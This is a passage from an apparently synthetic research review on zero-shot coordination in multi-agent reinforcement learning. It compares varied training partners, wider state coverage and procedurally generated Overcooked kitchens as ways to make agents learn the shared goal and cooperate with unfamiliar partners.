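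In seven Overcooked kitchens, with ten training partners and ten new test partners, this method matched or beat the single policy in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything and in all seven when their view was limited. In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues also varied the training pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested with 25 new ones. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but theirs improved more. *CooT*, which presents another method for adapting to partners during play, describes population methods as robust but often lacking efficient ways to adapt to partners unlike those in training.

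These results show that an explicit repertoire can beat a single policy. They are weaker evidence that the single policy was static, since the researchers infer this mainly from its scores, and in Counter Circuit those scores kept rising with the size of the pool. A single policy can also learn to adapt. In the action-matching game of Sriraman and colleagues, a fixed choice of action would match only one in eight of the evenly spread partners, yet single policies with a memory scored about 95%. That game is very simple, though, because one move shows the agent what its partner will keep doing, while in a kitchen the agent has to watch its partner for longer.

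Even if training with many partners leads to a static policy, the agent may still have learned the goal. A cook who fetches the onions, plates the soup and serves it without help, avoiding whoever else is there, would earn a moderate score with almost any partner without adapting to their division of labour. This cook would more plausibly have learned the goal of serving soup than a cook who only knows how to fit into familiar routines.

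### Failures in unfamiliar states

Stored responses and static policies both deal with partners' habits. But Gessler and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from poor state coverage rather than conflicting conventions, because a new partner creates situations that the agent never met in training.

They show the difference with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Pressing button *a*, counting from zero, lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. An even number always means a cat, whichever button Alice prefers, so the players have no convention to agree on. Ten pairs trained in self-play nevertheless did badly when the researchers swapped their partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice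 lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had no habits to learn from her, but he saw all the bulbs and scored perfectly with every Alice.

To test the same idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues widened the range of states without letting agents train with different partners. They had every pair of ten policies play together and saved every tenth state. Each policy then trained in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated the collecting and training ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play. An agent might therefore start in a muddle made by two mismatched policies, but its partner was still a copy of itself.

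| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

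In the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents did badly with one another, the extra starting states greatly raised cross-play scores, and pairings no longer failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor state coverage, and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

The support for this varies by kitchen. The gap nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination, but shrank by only 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring comes from better self-play, since some agents found faster strategies that scored around 300. Still, conflicting conventions could account for some of the remaining gap in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The agents also had indirect exposure to their test partners during training, because their starting states came from games played by earlier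 versions of the same ten policies they later met in cross-play. All ten drew on the same store of states, which may have made them more alike.

The failures also look like problems of coverage. Gessler and colleagues describe games between people and the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues put online. In Cramped Room, if the person leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or keep picking up an onion and putting it down, although they have learned every step needed to make more soup. This behaviour is incoherent, so it is closer to a capability failure than to the pursuit of a wrong goal.

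In Overcooked, partners with different routes and timing leave the kitchen in different states, so population training also widens coverage. If wider coverage can recover much of the lost score on its own, a better score after population training isn't good evidence that the agent can handle conflicting conventions, and is even weaker evidence that it has learned the goal. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, independently trained agents already play well together, so a good cross-play score is hardly evidence for any method. This doesn't prove that the gains in earlier results came from coverage, which would take an experiment that varies the partners while keeping the states the same.

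In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by penalising them for being in or near certain states. A partner penalised for entering one part of the kitchen finds another way to make soup, and the agent trains with these partners as well as with copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, the agent's cross-play score was 168, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play and 32 for plain self-play. Without the penalised partners, it fell to 38. The penalties change both the partners' habits and the states the agent meets, so either change could explain the result.

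### Kitchens where coverage isn't enough

Gessler and colleagues also designed new kitchens, called OvercookedV2, in which seeing more states shouldn't be enough. Each cook sees only the nearby tiles, and only one can see which of several recipes the customer wants. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some layouts, the informed cook can give up points to press a button that displays the recipe. In others, the cooks have to work out a signal as they play, using feedback after each delivery, or one has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot.

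Agents with the added starting states still did well with copies of themselves (self-play) and mostly badly with others (cross-play). In the simpler of the two layouts that call for a new signal, they scored 161 in self-play and −55 in cross-play. But in the simpler layout that relies on watching the other cook, the added states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Wider coverage helps in some layouts but doesn't resolve conflicting signals.

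Partner variety didn't resolve them either. Fictitious Co-Play scored higher in cross-play than the agents with added states in four of the six layouts, but its scores in those four ranged from only 6 to 46. A cook who never delivers anything scores 0, so most of this advantage could come from fewer wrong deliveries. The researchers note that their population was fairly small and that a larger one might have helped. The comparison gives little sign that the agents had learned to find out what the customer wanted and serve it.

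### Adapting to partners without a common goal

With a small population of partners, an agent can store one response per partner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with a population too varied for that. The agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each gains by defecting, so their interests are partly opposed. Each agent trained on its own reward.

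Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple random opponent. Each random opponent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these at random for each opponent and didn't tell the agent which opponent it was facing. The agents learned to work out an opponent's policy during the 100 rounds of a game and shift to the best response. The researchers call this in-context best response because the network's weights stay fixed while the agent adapts.

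The agents also came to cooperate with each other, because each tried to extort the other. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it, the new one learned to steer the adaptive agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share. When they then trained two of these extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. In the original set-up, agents learned to defect against each other if the researchers either removed the random opponents or told the agents whom they were playing instead of leaving them to work it out.

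This is some of the clearest evidence that varied partners can teach a general skill. The agents adapted to opponents they had never met, and no finite list could hold a separate response for every possible opponent. But each agent used the skill to increase its own reward, exploiting its partner when it could. If agents learned to adapt in the same way in a game with a shared reward, the variety of partners would explain their ability to adapt, but they would use it toward a common outcome because the reward was shared.

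### When a wide enough repertoire amounts to the goal

Defenders of the goal-learning argument can reply to all three mechanisms by pointing out that Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. On that view, it may not matter whether an agent's responses come from a list or from pursuing a goal, as long as they cover enough partners and states.

The reply can be made exact. Suppose a repertoire π_rep and a policy π_goal that pursues the shared goal take the same actions in every situation that training covered, and that each game pays between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that a test game reaches a situation outside that coverage. Until then, the two policies play the game identically, so their average scores can differ only because of the games that leave the covered range:

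$$\left|J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{rep}})-J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{goal}})\right|\le\varepsilon$$

In the button game, ε is zero once Bob has trained with the random Alice. He may have memorised all 2*N* bulbs or learned to tell odd numbers from even ones. No game with those bulbs could show which he did, but adding a new button could.

A larger task in Kang and colleagues' work comes close to this. Four agents on a small grid must each reach a different destination, and there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Agents trained in self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the penalised partners scored 957 with agents from other runs. They may have learned to head for whichever destination is free, or they may have learned a response to each arrangement, but the difference hardly matters on that grid with partners of that kind.

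In larger tasks, though, training covers only a small part of what could happen, and a low ε for one group of test partners doesn't guarantee a low ε for another. The bound also holds equally for a policy that pursues a rival goal, as long as it matches the repertoire in every situation training covered. The reply therefore works only if training includes situations where the shared goal and its rivals call for different actions, and if the reward favours the action that serves the shared goal. If a cook trained with a thousand partners who took every possible route through the kitchen but all plated promptly, its coverage would be very wide, but the training still wouldn't distinguish aiming for full pots from aiming for served soup.

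## The case that varied environments teach the task better than varied partners

Another rival to the goal-learning argument is that agents learn the task because layouts, starting positions and goal locations change, and that varied partners may not be necessary at all. If the onions in a cooking task are always in the top left corner, an agent gets the same reward for learning "go to the top left corner" as for learning "find the onions", however many partners it trains with. It can therefore learn to work with every partner and still know the task only as a list of places. Once the onions move, going to the corner no longer earns the same reward as finding them.

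Jha and colleagues make this case with a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation. Their agent plays only with a copy of itself, but each game has a newly generated layout. This is a hard test of the idea because self-play typically produces private conventions.

### The same average, taken over something else

Write *J*(π_c, π_p; *m*) for a pair's expected return in layout *m*. Population training keeps the layout fixed and averages over partners from a population *P*. Cross-Environment Cooperation keeps the partner fixed, as a copy of the agent, and averages over layouts drawn from a distribution *M*:

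$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim P}\left[J(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\right]}_{\text{many partners, one layout}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[J(\pi_c,\pi_c;m)\right]}_{\text{one partner, many layouts}}$$

In this framework a layout affects only the starting state. The positions of walls, pots and goals are part of the state, while the transition rule and the reward function are the same in every layout. If ρ₀^*m* is the distribution of starting states in layout *m*, averaging over layouts is therefore the same as ordinary self-play from the pooled distribution

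$$\bar\rho_0=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[\rho_0^m\right]$$

So formally, the method widens state coverage. Gessler and colleagues did the same for their self-play agents by giving them saved starting states, but those states all came from one kitchen. A new partner instead changes how the world responds to the agent's actions.

### Two agents and two squares

Jha and colleagues first compare the approaches in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid that has two green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and a step with the agents on different green squares adds 3. In the fixed version, the squares are equally far from both agents, so the layout gives no reason to prefer one assignment of squares over the other. Agents trained in one self-play run may learn "red goes up, blue goes down", and agents trained in another may learn the reverse. When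 red from one run is paired with blue from the other, both head for the same square.

An agent that trains with a population can do better by learning "go up if the other goes down, and down if the other goes up". That rule handles both conventions, but it still refers to up and down. If the squares move a few cells, or the agents start somewhere else, it no longer leads to a green square.

For the cross-environment agents, the researchers placed the agents and the squares at random in each training game, and kept the fixed version out of training. They then tested agents from separate runs together on the fixed version. An ideal agent would need three steps to reach its square and would then collect 3 − 1 = 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. Compared with 2 points on all 100 steps, that gives

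$$\frac{97\times 2-3\times 1}{100\times 2}=\frac{191}{200}=0.955$$

The cross-environment agents scored 0.931 with partners and an arrangement they had never encountered, about 2.5% below the ideal. They scored 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. Agents trained with a population of partners on the fixed version beat plain self-play on that version, but failed when the squares moved.

Jha and colleagues don't isolate why shuffling the squares helps an agent deal with a stranger, but one explanation is that random positions usually put each agent nearer to one of the squares. Taking the nearer square unless the other agent is getting there first would then work in most games, and separate training runs could easily arrive at a similar rule. Memory also matters, since a version of the agent without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, never reached a positive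 score in 300 million training steps.

The cross-environment agents kept their lead with new partners in two variations of the game, but they scored much lower in the second. When each agent could see only a 3-by-3 area, they scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the population-trained agents and 0.03 for self-play. The second variation added two pink squares, and the pair earned the reward if they stood on opposite green squares or opposite pink ones. On the arrangement the other agents had trained on, the cross-environment agents scored 0.404 with new partners, less than half their score in the original game, while the population-trained agents scored 0.251. Shuffling positions gives an agent no reason to prefer green to pink, so different runs may have settled on different colours, although Jha and colleagues conclude only that the effect of task complexity needs more study.

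### Kitchens by the million

To repeat the comparison in Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random along them. It ensures that at least one of each is within reach, adds some extras, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from cross-environment training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

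Agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T earned no reward on 100 new kitchens from this generator. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. The cross-environment agents made soup in these kitchens with partners from other training runs.

The zero is weak evidence about the effect of partners, because the population-trained agents had each learned in only one kitchen. They would be expected to fail in a different one whether they had met one partner or a thousand. The five standard kitchens allow a fairer comparison, since only the single-kitchen agents had trained in them. Jha and colleagues found that the cross-environment agents had the highest average score with partners from other runs there, too. Training the cross-environment agents for a further 100 million steps of self-play in one of those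 kitchens raised their score there considerably, but made them worse in the 100 new ones.

They also considered whether every run of a method had settled on the same convention, such as always walking clockwise, which would let its agents do well together without being able to adapt to anyone. To test this, they paired agents from different methods and found that the cross-environment agents cooperated with the others about as well as population-trained agents did.

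Kang and colleagues ran the method again as a baseline for their own, and their results favour it less. These are average scores when agents from separate runs of the same method played together:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 |
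| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 |

Training in varied kitchens beat plain self-play in all four cases, but Fictitious Co-Play did clearly better than varied kitchens in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination and about as well in the other two. The cross-environment agents trained for 3 billion steps and the Fictitious Co-Play agents for only 30 million, whereas Jha and colleagues gave both the same amount of training. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. The claim that varied environments beat varied partners within a familiar kitchen rests on one team's comparison, and another team's results favor varied partners.

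### An older and more mixed picture

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had already studied both kinds of variety in four games, including Overcooked. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their own destinations without colliding. In HarvestPatch, six players gather apples that grow back only if some are left nearby, so a greedy player gains at the group's expense. Capture the Flag pits two teams of two against each other.

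To test environment diversity, the researchers trained agents with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. Training on more levels improved results on new levels in all four games, and the gap between familiar and new levels had almost closed by 1,000 training levels. However, it sometimes lowered scores on familiar levels. In Capture the Flag, the agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on wins and losses, rose steadily on new levels from 258 to 1,369. On the one level that all the agents had trained on, it peaked at 1,245 with 100 training levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000.

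The researchers also mixed agents from different training sets. In Overcooked, a pair's score in new kitchens rose with the number of kitchens either cook had trained in. In HarvestPatch, the highest earner was an agent that had trained on a single level and played among agents that had trained on 10,000. The lowest earner had trained on 10,000 levels and played among agents that had trained on one. This suggests that broad training in HarvestPatch benefited an agent's co-players but not the agent itself, so results from a game with a shared reward may not carry over to one where interests conflict.

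To test population diversity, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents on a single level, and also populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. They measured diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen members would act differently in the same situation, and it rose with population size in every game. Agents from larger populations did better in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and most of the improvement came from going from one agent to two. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size had no detectable effect on reward.

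Varying the environment helped more reliably than varying partners, but the experiments measured different things. Training on more levels helped agents play new levels, while training with more partners helped them play with strangers on a familiar level in two of the four games. McKee and colleagues didn't train agents with large amounts of both kinds of variety, so their results can't show which an agent would learn more from if it had both. They also caution that the number of levels is a rough measure of environment diversity, because levels can differ in ways that don't matter to the agents.

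### How people rated the agents

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each person played several rounds of 200 time steps with different agents in random order and answered questions after each round. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen. With human partners, they scored higher than agents trained by plain self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

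People's ratings put the agents in a different order, with the cross-environment agents rated the most adaptable, the most consistent, the most enjoyable and the least frustrating. The statistically significant advantage over E3T that the researchers report is for the version with extra training in the test kitchen. The cross-environment agents also bumped into people least often.

The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts readily will go along with a person who plays badly, and so lose points, while E3T may keep to a more efficient plan and leave the person to adapt. That would fit both results. It would also mean that people preferred the agent that got less soup served, even though the reward is for serving soup.

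### Sequences of moves or the structure of the task

Jha and colleagues argue that agents trained in one kitchen fail in new ones because they learn low-level sequences, such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact". Practicing the same task in many kitchen layouts, they say, teaches an agent the structure of the task, such as "cook onions and deliver them".

Their most direct evidence is a set of maps of how often agents visited each cell in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent always went clockwise round the central counter and another always anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. The self-play agents seemed to use at most one of the two pots. A cross-environment agent spread its visits more evenly and could work with both of them. The researchers acknowledge that evenly spread visits prove nothing by themselves, because an agent moving at random would also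 produce them. But this agent spent most of its time next to the pots, onions, plates and serving area.

That pattern makes it hard to describe the agent as following a fixed route, and success in 100 new kitchens makes it harder still. The contrast with single-kitchen agents is less certain, because the researchers infer from those agents' failures that they learned movement sequences. An agent that knew the goal was to make soup could fail in the same way if its network had only ever had to recognise a pot in one place. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would be a capability failure, which is not evidence about the agent's goal either way.

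An agent can also learn "task structure" that covers only part of the task. The rule "walk to the nearest pot that isn't full and add an onion" is about objects and works in any kitchen, but it leaves out serving. Self-play limits how incomplete such a rule can be. When one policy controls both cooks, soup reaches the counter only if that policy plates and serves as well as filling pots. The cook from the earlier sections, who fills pots and never learns to handle a dish, can only result from training with a partner who does the plating. People who argue for partner diversity tend to overlook this advantage of training with a copy.

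### Conventions that move with the furniture

If training on varied layouts teaches agents only the task, agents from separate training runs should have no conflicting conventions. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Cross-Environment Cooperation, tested this in a foraging game. Two agents move on a grid with two goal locations and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers varied the goal locations in training and held out some locations and partners for testing.

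All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation still worked in new locations, but its score fell when the partner was new. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the method Zhang and colleagues propose, which varies both partners and locations. They conclude that in this game "environment diversity alone does not prevent self-play agents from forming conventions".

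A difference between the two small games could explain the opposite results. In Dual Destination the agents need to reach different squares, and the layout often suggests who should take which. In the foraging game they need to reach the same goal, and the layout doesn't determine which one. "Go to the higher goal" works in every layout if both agents follow it, and so does "go to the goal further to the left". When goals are placed at random, those two rules pick the same goal about half the time. Zhang and colleagues don't say which rules their agents followed, so this is only an illustration of how a convention can keep working however much the layouts vary.

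The training objective has no way to remove such a rule. Suppose a policy π_κ follows a convention κ that leads to the best possible result in every layout when both sides follow it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[J(\pi_\kappa,\pi_\kappa;m)\right]=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\left[J(\pi,\pi;m)\right]$$

and no other policy can earn more in self-play, however many layouts *M* contains. Varied layouts put pressure only on conventions that depend on where things are. This mirrors the weakness of varied partners, which put no pressure on a habit that all the partners share.

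Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same thing in Overcooked. They examined eight self-play agents that had each trained across many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, with an onion in hand, some of the agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. To measure such differences across a whole kitchen, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{a}\pi_j(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_j(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

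Here π_*j* is one of *N* agents, and π̄ is the average of their action probabilities. The logarithm compares how likely one agent is to take action *a* in state *s* with how likely the agents are on average, so the result is zero when they all behave alike and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, it was 0.299 for the agents trained in many kitchens and 0.309 for the self-play agents in the Fictitious Co-Play population, which had each trained in one. Training in millions of different kitchens apparently didn't make separate runs behave more alike overall, although the result varied by kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the agents trained in many kitchens differed less, at 0.245 compared with 0.384. Different actions don't always mean clashing conventions, but the lower foraging scores when strangers meet show that conventions do clash there.

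### Varying both at once

If varied layouts leave some conventions standing, the remaining differences between runs can serve as training material. This is the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. In the first stage, they train several agents by self-play across generated layouts, and save each one early, midway and late in training so that the partners also differ in skill. In the second stage, they freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, again across generated layouts:

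$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim M,\;\pi_p\sim P_M}\left[J(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\right]$$

where *P_M* is the population from the first stage. In Overcooked, six agents saved at three points supplied the partners.

Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's partly random partner to cross-environment training. In the five standard kitchens, the combined agents averaged 28 points with partners from other runs, while agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation alone averaged 131. The combined agents also earned about half as much reward in training. The researchers suspected that learning with both noisy partners and changing kitchens required larger networks and longer training.

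Zhang and colleagues' answer was to give the agent a second thing to learn. A recurrent network summarises the game so far in a set of numbers, *z*. One part of the agent uses *z* to choose an action, and another uses *z* and the chosen action to predict the next state. The prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta\left(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t^c\right)\right]$$

and training maximises the expected return minus λ times this loss. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on how the kitchen works, so *z* has to carry information about both for the prediction to be good. When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents fell.

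The full method had the best average score with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, none of which it had trained in, and it beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in 100 new kitchens. In a study with 73 people, each assigned to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, it scored significantly higher than the five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The study did not include E3T, which had beaten the cross-environment agents when paired with people in the earlier study.

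Varied partners may not explain the whole gain. Compared with Cross-Environment Cooperation, the new method both changes the partners and adds the prediction task, and it first needs a population whose members each train for 3 billion steps. The foraging result is the best reason to think the partners matter, because Cross-Environment Cooperation was weak there specifically when the partner was unfamiliar.

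Other teams had already reported combining varied partners with varied kitchens, although Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had done so successfully. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), You, Ha and colleagues keep frozen earlier versions of the agent as partners and, for each one, a list of the kitchens where the pair scores worst. Training favours the partner with the lowest score on its list, then the kitchens where that pair does badly. When paired in five unseen kitchens with a program that imitates human play, the resulting agents beat agents trained by self-play on varied kitchens alone. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a method that generates partners during training, picks those from whom the agent has most to learn, and can select kitchens at the same time. Its tests include the benchmark from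 *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024), which pairs agents with new partners in unknown kitchens. Jha and colleagues had pointed out that agents scored poorly with new partners on that benchmark, and that its generator can produce kitchens where no soup can be made. The later methods reportedly beat their baselines, so varied partners and varied kitchens seem to work well together once training can cope with both.

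### What the combined agent keeps track of

Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to guess from their agent's *z* whether its current partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The guesses were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The researchers found no such pattern when they ran the same analysis on the hidden layer of a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent. In games with people, the players the classifier labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues' agent also predicted its partner's next movement better than chance, whether the partner was a person or another agent.

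The information affects behaviour. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer, apparently because the partner is likely to supply what is missing. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and add the last onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five kitchens, the agents' choices in the same state depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain.

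This response is more flexible than following a stored route. An agent that wants soup and adjusts to the help available would make this choice, but so would an agent that was trying to fill pots. The researchers say that *z* captures a partner's broad skill level and not its specific intentions. They examined what the agent represents about its partner, but not whether anything in *z* represents a served soup as the goal, so their analysis can't settle which description is right.

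### New layouts under an old reward rule

All of these kitchens share one reward function. Jha and colleagues state this as part of their framework, and Zhang and colleagues adopt it, so a delivered soup earns the same reward in every layout. Varied layouts can therefore separate the goal from anything tied to a place. An agent that had learned to visit the top left corner would have earned very little reward across so many different kitchens. The success of the cross-environment agents rules out that aim, which varied partners in a single kitchen can't do.

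The 100 new kitchens provide less evidence that an agent learned the shared goal than one might expect from 100 tests, because the same generator produced them and the training kitchens, with the same kinds of objects, the same recipe and walls from the same five plans. Any aim that earned reward across the training kitchens would very probably earn it in the new ones too, whether or not it was the shared goal. For example, serving areas always have the same colour, so an agent that had learned to bring full dishes to a tile of that colour would pass every test. Detecting this would require a kitchen in which the colour and the serving area are in different places, which the generator never produces because it moves both together.

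The cross-environment agents' habit of giving way to people may be a mild case of the same problem. Collisions waste time in every kitchen, so avoiding them goes along with reward wherever the agent trains. Jha and colleagues call the habit a general norm and count it as a success, which it is when it prevents a blocked passage. They also observed that the agents give way even when this may reduce their reward. They didn't measure how many fewer soups get delivered as a result, and an agent could step aside too often because it misjudges where a person is going. But an agent that kept giving way while finished soup stood waiting would have learned to avoid collisions, which helps in every kitchen, as if that were the goal.

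## Whether more varied training partners improve play with strangers

Playing well with strangers is different from having learned the goal, because an agent that gives way too readily could still get along with almost any partner. But the goal-learning argument does predict that an agent trained with more varied partners will score higher with partners it has never met, since variety should push it away from shortcuts that work only with particular partners. The rival accounts, in which partners teach a repertoire or widen state coverage, predict the same improvement. Higher scores therefore can't favour one account over another, but if more variety made play worse, that would be a problem for all three.

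### Partners who differ in skill

The best-known test is Fictitious Co-Play. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds and saved three versions (checkpoints) of each: untrained, trained until it earned half its final reward, and fully trained. The new agent then trained with these 96 frozen partners, which differed in their conventions because of the seeds and in skill because of the checkpoints.

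The researchers compared this with three other methods. The first was plain self-play, and the second was population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. In the third, a network learns to imitate recorded human games, and an agent then trains with that network as its partner.

Each resulting agent played in the five standard kitchens with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a model trained to imitate humans from a separate half of the recordings, self-play agents trained from new random seeds, and untrained agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries with all three. With the human-imitation model, it did better than even the agent that had trained with a model of that kind.

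Strouse and colleagues then changed what the partner population contained. They removed the checkpoints, varied the size and memory of the partners' networks, or did both. These are the average deliveries per game of 540 time steps:

| Test partner | Seeds and checkpoints | Seeds only | Seeds, checkpoints and network types | Seeds and network types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
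| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The goal-learning argument relies on partners with different conventions, which in this design come from the seeds. Yet when the checkpoints were left out of training, deliveries fell by 56% with the human imitation and by 88% with untrained agents. Some of the loss may come from having a third as many distinct partners. Still, the range of skill that the checkpoints add evidently mattered a lot, and training with only the 32 separately trained experts prepared the agent poorly for partners who played differently.

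The untrained partners, who make up a third of the population, hardly ever plate or serve soup, so a cook that only fills pots would earn almost nothing with them. Training therefore strongly discourages the agent from stopping at full pots. The 8.6 deliveries with untrained partners confirm that the agent can do nearly the whole job itself. This is better evidence about its goal than its higher score with skilled partners, who might have done the plating for it. The agent could still have learned two separate responses, one for unskilled partners and one for skilled ones.

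### Results with people

Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison). As before, removing the checkpoints significantly reduced deliveries.

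People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others. But their preferences didn't always match how much soup their teams delivered. They preferred the agent trained with a model that imitated humans to the one trained through population play, although teams with these two agents delivered similar amounts.

The recorded games suggest why the method worked. People often stood still, which training partners in self-play and population play rarely did. Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with partners who moved little, and in four of the five kitchens it spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used its preferred pot only about 55.5% of the time, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Always using the same pot is a shortcut that works while the partner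 uses the other one. The Fictitious Co-Play agent relied less on this shortcut, which is consistent with the goal-learning argument, but broader experience of kitchens with a full pot could have had the same effect.

### More partners, with diminishing returns

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared agents trained with 15, 30 and 45 partners for the same total number of steps. Agents with more training partners cooperated better with unseen ones. The paper also tested an agent whose training partners covered only part of the range of behaviour. In a lever game where each partner repeats a sequence of five actions, the possible partners were sorted and the agent trained with the first 60. Some sequences were therefore common in training and others never appeared, and the agent adapted less well to the partners it hadn't met.

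*PopGen* varies the number of different partners without changing the amount of practice. Every training pool has eight partners, including copies, so a pool with one distinct partner contains that partner eight times. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the agent's performance with new partners by 34%, after which the gains levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that a few partners capture most of the variety that matters in Overcooked. McKee and colleagues had similarly found that most of the benefit came from adding a second agent.

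Such a plateau is compatible with all three accounts. An agent may have given up its shortcuts after meeting four kinds of partner, stored a response to each kind, or seen most of the states that new partners produce. The plateau does show that the number of partners is a poor measure of variety. Adding a partner who plays like the earlier ones changes almost nothing, so researchers have looked for ways to make partners differ.

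### Differences that make no difference

One approach is to reward partners directly for behaving differently. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) trains all the partners in parallel by self-play, with a bonus for the entropy of their average policy. Entropy, written *H*, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if the partners always take the same action in a given state and highest if, taken together, they choose all six actions equally often. The entropy of the average policy π̄ in state *s* splits into two parts:

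$$H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\mathrm{JSD}(s)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}H\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

One part of the bonus, the Jensen–Shannon divergence JSD(*s*), measures how much the partners' choices differ from each other in state *s*. The other part is the average randomness of each partner's own choices. Partners can therefore earn the bonus by adopting different habits or by acting more randomly, but random actions alone don't create a new convention.

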